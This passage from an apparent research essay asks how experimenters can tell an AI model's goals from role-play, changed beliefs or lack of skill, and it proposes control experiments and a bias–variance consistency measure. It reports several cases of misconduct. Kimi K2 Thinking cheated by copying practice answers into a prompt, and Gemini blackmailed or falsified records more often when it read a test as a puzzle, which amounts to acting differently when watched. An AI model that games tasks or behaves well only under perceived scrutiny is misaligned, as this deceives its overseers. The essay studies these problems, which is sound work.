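These tests work only if the experimenter changes one thing and leaves the rest of the agent's beliefs and goals alone. *If we had a misalignment warning shot* describes another case that shows how hard this is. Kimi K2 Thinking had to write a prompt that would make an older model better at math, and it often cheated by copying answers from its practice problems into the prompt. When the investigators made it write down after each turn whether it was at risk of doing this, it stopped. They inferred that it had cheated through poor judgment. But the question also indicates that someone cares about the answer and may be checking, so a model that had known all along that it was cheating might have stopped too.

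Smith and colleagues describe a more basic problem with experiments on language models. Experimenters often establish what a model believes in one conversation, then assume it has the same belief in another. If the model contradicts that belief in the second, they conclude that it is lying. But the new prompt may have changed the belief, or the model may be playing a role.

They found apparent examples of both. When a prompt told Google's Gemini that it was Qwen, a Chinese model, it was very difficult to get Gemini to say otherwise. Neither telling it to "pretend" to be Qwen nor asking it to be an obviously fictional character had this effect. Smith and colleagues therefore think the original prompt changed what Gemini believed about itself. If so, an experimenter who recorded its answers as lies would be wrong.

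Role-play looks different. One prompt from MASK, a set of honesty tests, cast Gemini 2.5 Pro as a Secret Service agent guarding documents under the White House and hiding a security breach from the president. Gemini replied with stage directions describing how it snapped to attention. With the MASK prompts, telling the model that it could stop role-playing almost always brought back its usual identity. When the researchers asked what job the person who wrote such a prompt probably had, Gemini very often guessed AI safety researcher. A model that thinks it is writing fiction has no one to deceive, so its false statements are poor evidence that it has a goal of deceiving people.

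The model's interpretation of its situation may also affect whether it behaves badly. Google DeepMind's *Models May Behave Worse When Eval Aware* examined Gemini in three sets of tests that tempt a model to act unethically, for example by blackmailing an executive or falsifying patient records. A second language model classified Gemini's reasoning by how it interpreted the situation. Gemini acted unethically less often than usual when its reasoning treated the situation as a trap or a safety test, and more often when its reasoning treated it as a puzzle or a simulation.

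A model that blackmails someone because it thinks it is playing a game might behave well if it understood the situation, but its actions alone make it look like a model with a bad goal. Google DeepMind cautions that the evidence from Gemini is not causal, because nobody assigned the model's beliefs at random. The same tendency might lead a model both to call a situation a puzzle and to act unethically in it. A false belief also wouldn't make the behavior harmless, since a real situation might look like a puzzle too.

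One way to deal with these problems is to use controls that have the same surface behavior but a different cause. *Position* (2026), a paper calling for stronger evidence in misalignment research, does this for classifiers meant to detect deception from a model's internal activity. In its controls, a model makes false statements without trying to fool anyone, for example by being sarcastic, playing a game in which only wrong answers count, or speaking as a medieval peasant. If a classifier also reports deception in these cases, it is probably detecting falsehood rather than the intention to deceive. Similar controls could help test for goals, if experimenters have independent reasons to think the control model lacks the goal.

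### Consistency as a substitute for competence

All these experiments compare explanations that name a goal. An observer might hope to avoid this by asking only whether an agent fails in the same way each time. An agent that always ends up in the same wrong place seems to be pursuing something, while one that ends up somewhere different on each attempt seems to have lost its way. Hägele and colleagues make this idea precise with their split between bias, the consistent part of a model's error, and variance:

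error = bias² + variance

error-incoherence = variance / error

In the corridor, bias is the distance from the agent's average final cell to the target, and variance is the average squared distance of its final cells from that average. If the target is the coin in cell 1 and the agent makes two moves from cell 3, three different agents get these scores:

| Agent | Variance | Bias² | Error-incoherence |
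|---|---|---|---|
| Always walks to cell 5 | 0 | 16 | 0 |
| Always steps right, then left | 0 | 4 | 0 |
| Makes each move at random | 2 | 4 | 1/3 |

The first two agents are equally consistent, although one walks efficiently to cell 5 and the other gets nowhere. Consistency therefore doesn't distinguish an agent with the wrong goal from one that reliably gets stuck, like the agent with the upside-down view. Hägele and colleagues found something similar when they trained networks of different sizes to imitate a program that moves step by step toward the lowest point of a mathematical function. Beyond a certain point, the smaller networks could no longer follow the right path and got stuck, which reduced their variance and so made them more consistent.

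An agent can also be competent without being consistent. Suppose there is a coin at each end of the corridor and the agent always collects one, choosing between them at random. The variance of its final position is 4, twice that of the agent that moves at random.

The method still needs a target. If the target were cell 3 instead of the coin, the randomly moving agent would have no bias, and its error-incoherence would rise from 1/3 to 1. Hägele and colleagues chose mainly tasks with clear right answers because "bias is only defined relative to a target". For open-ended questions about safety, they could measure only how much a model's answers varied. Claude Sonnet 4 gave a different response in nearly every sample when asked about being disconnected, but without a target, they could not calculate what share of its error came from inconsistency.

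They also suggest dividing bias into the gap between the model's average behavior and its training objective, and the gap between that objective and what the designers intended. This would separate goal misgeneralization from a badly chosen reward. But it wouldn't separate a wrong goal from a steady lack of skill, the two failures at issue here, because both belong in the first gap.

Consistency is more informative when the situation changes between attempts. If each corridor agent starts in cells 2, 3 and 4 on separate attempts, with just enough moves to reach cell 5 each time, one that always walks right will always finish there, while one that alternates between right and left will finish in different places. In CoinRun, the agent reaches the far wall in levels where different arrangements of saws, enemies and chasms require different jumps, which would be hard to do without some skill.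 The observer doesn't have to guess the goal beforehand, because the place where the agent keeps ending up suggests one. But the observer has to compare destinations to notice this, because the agent's jumps are different in every level.
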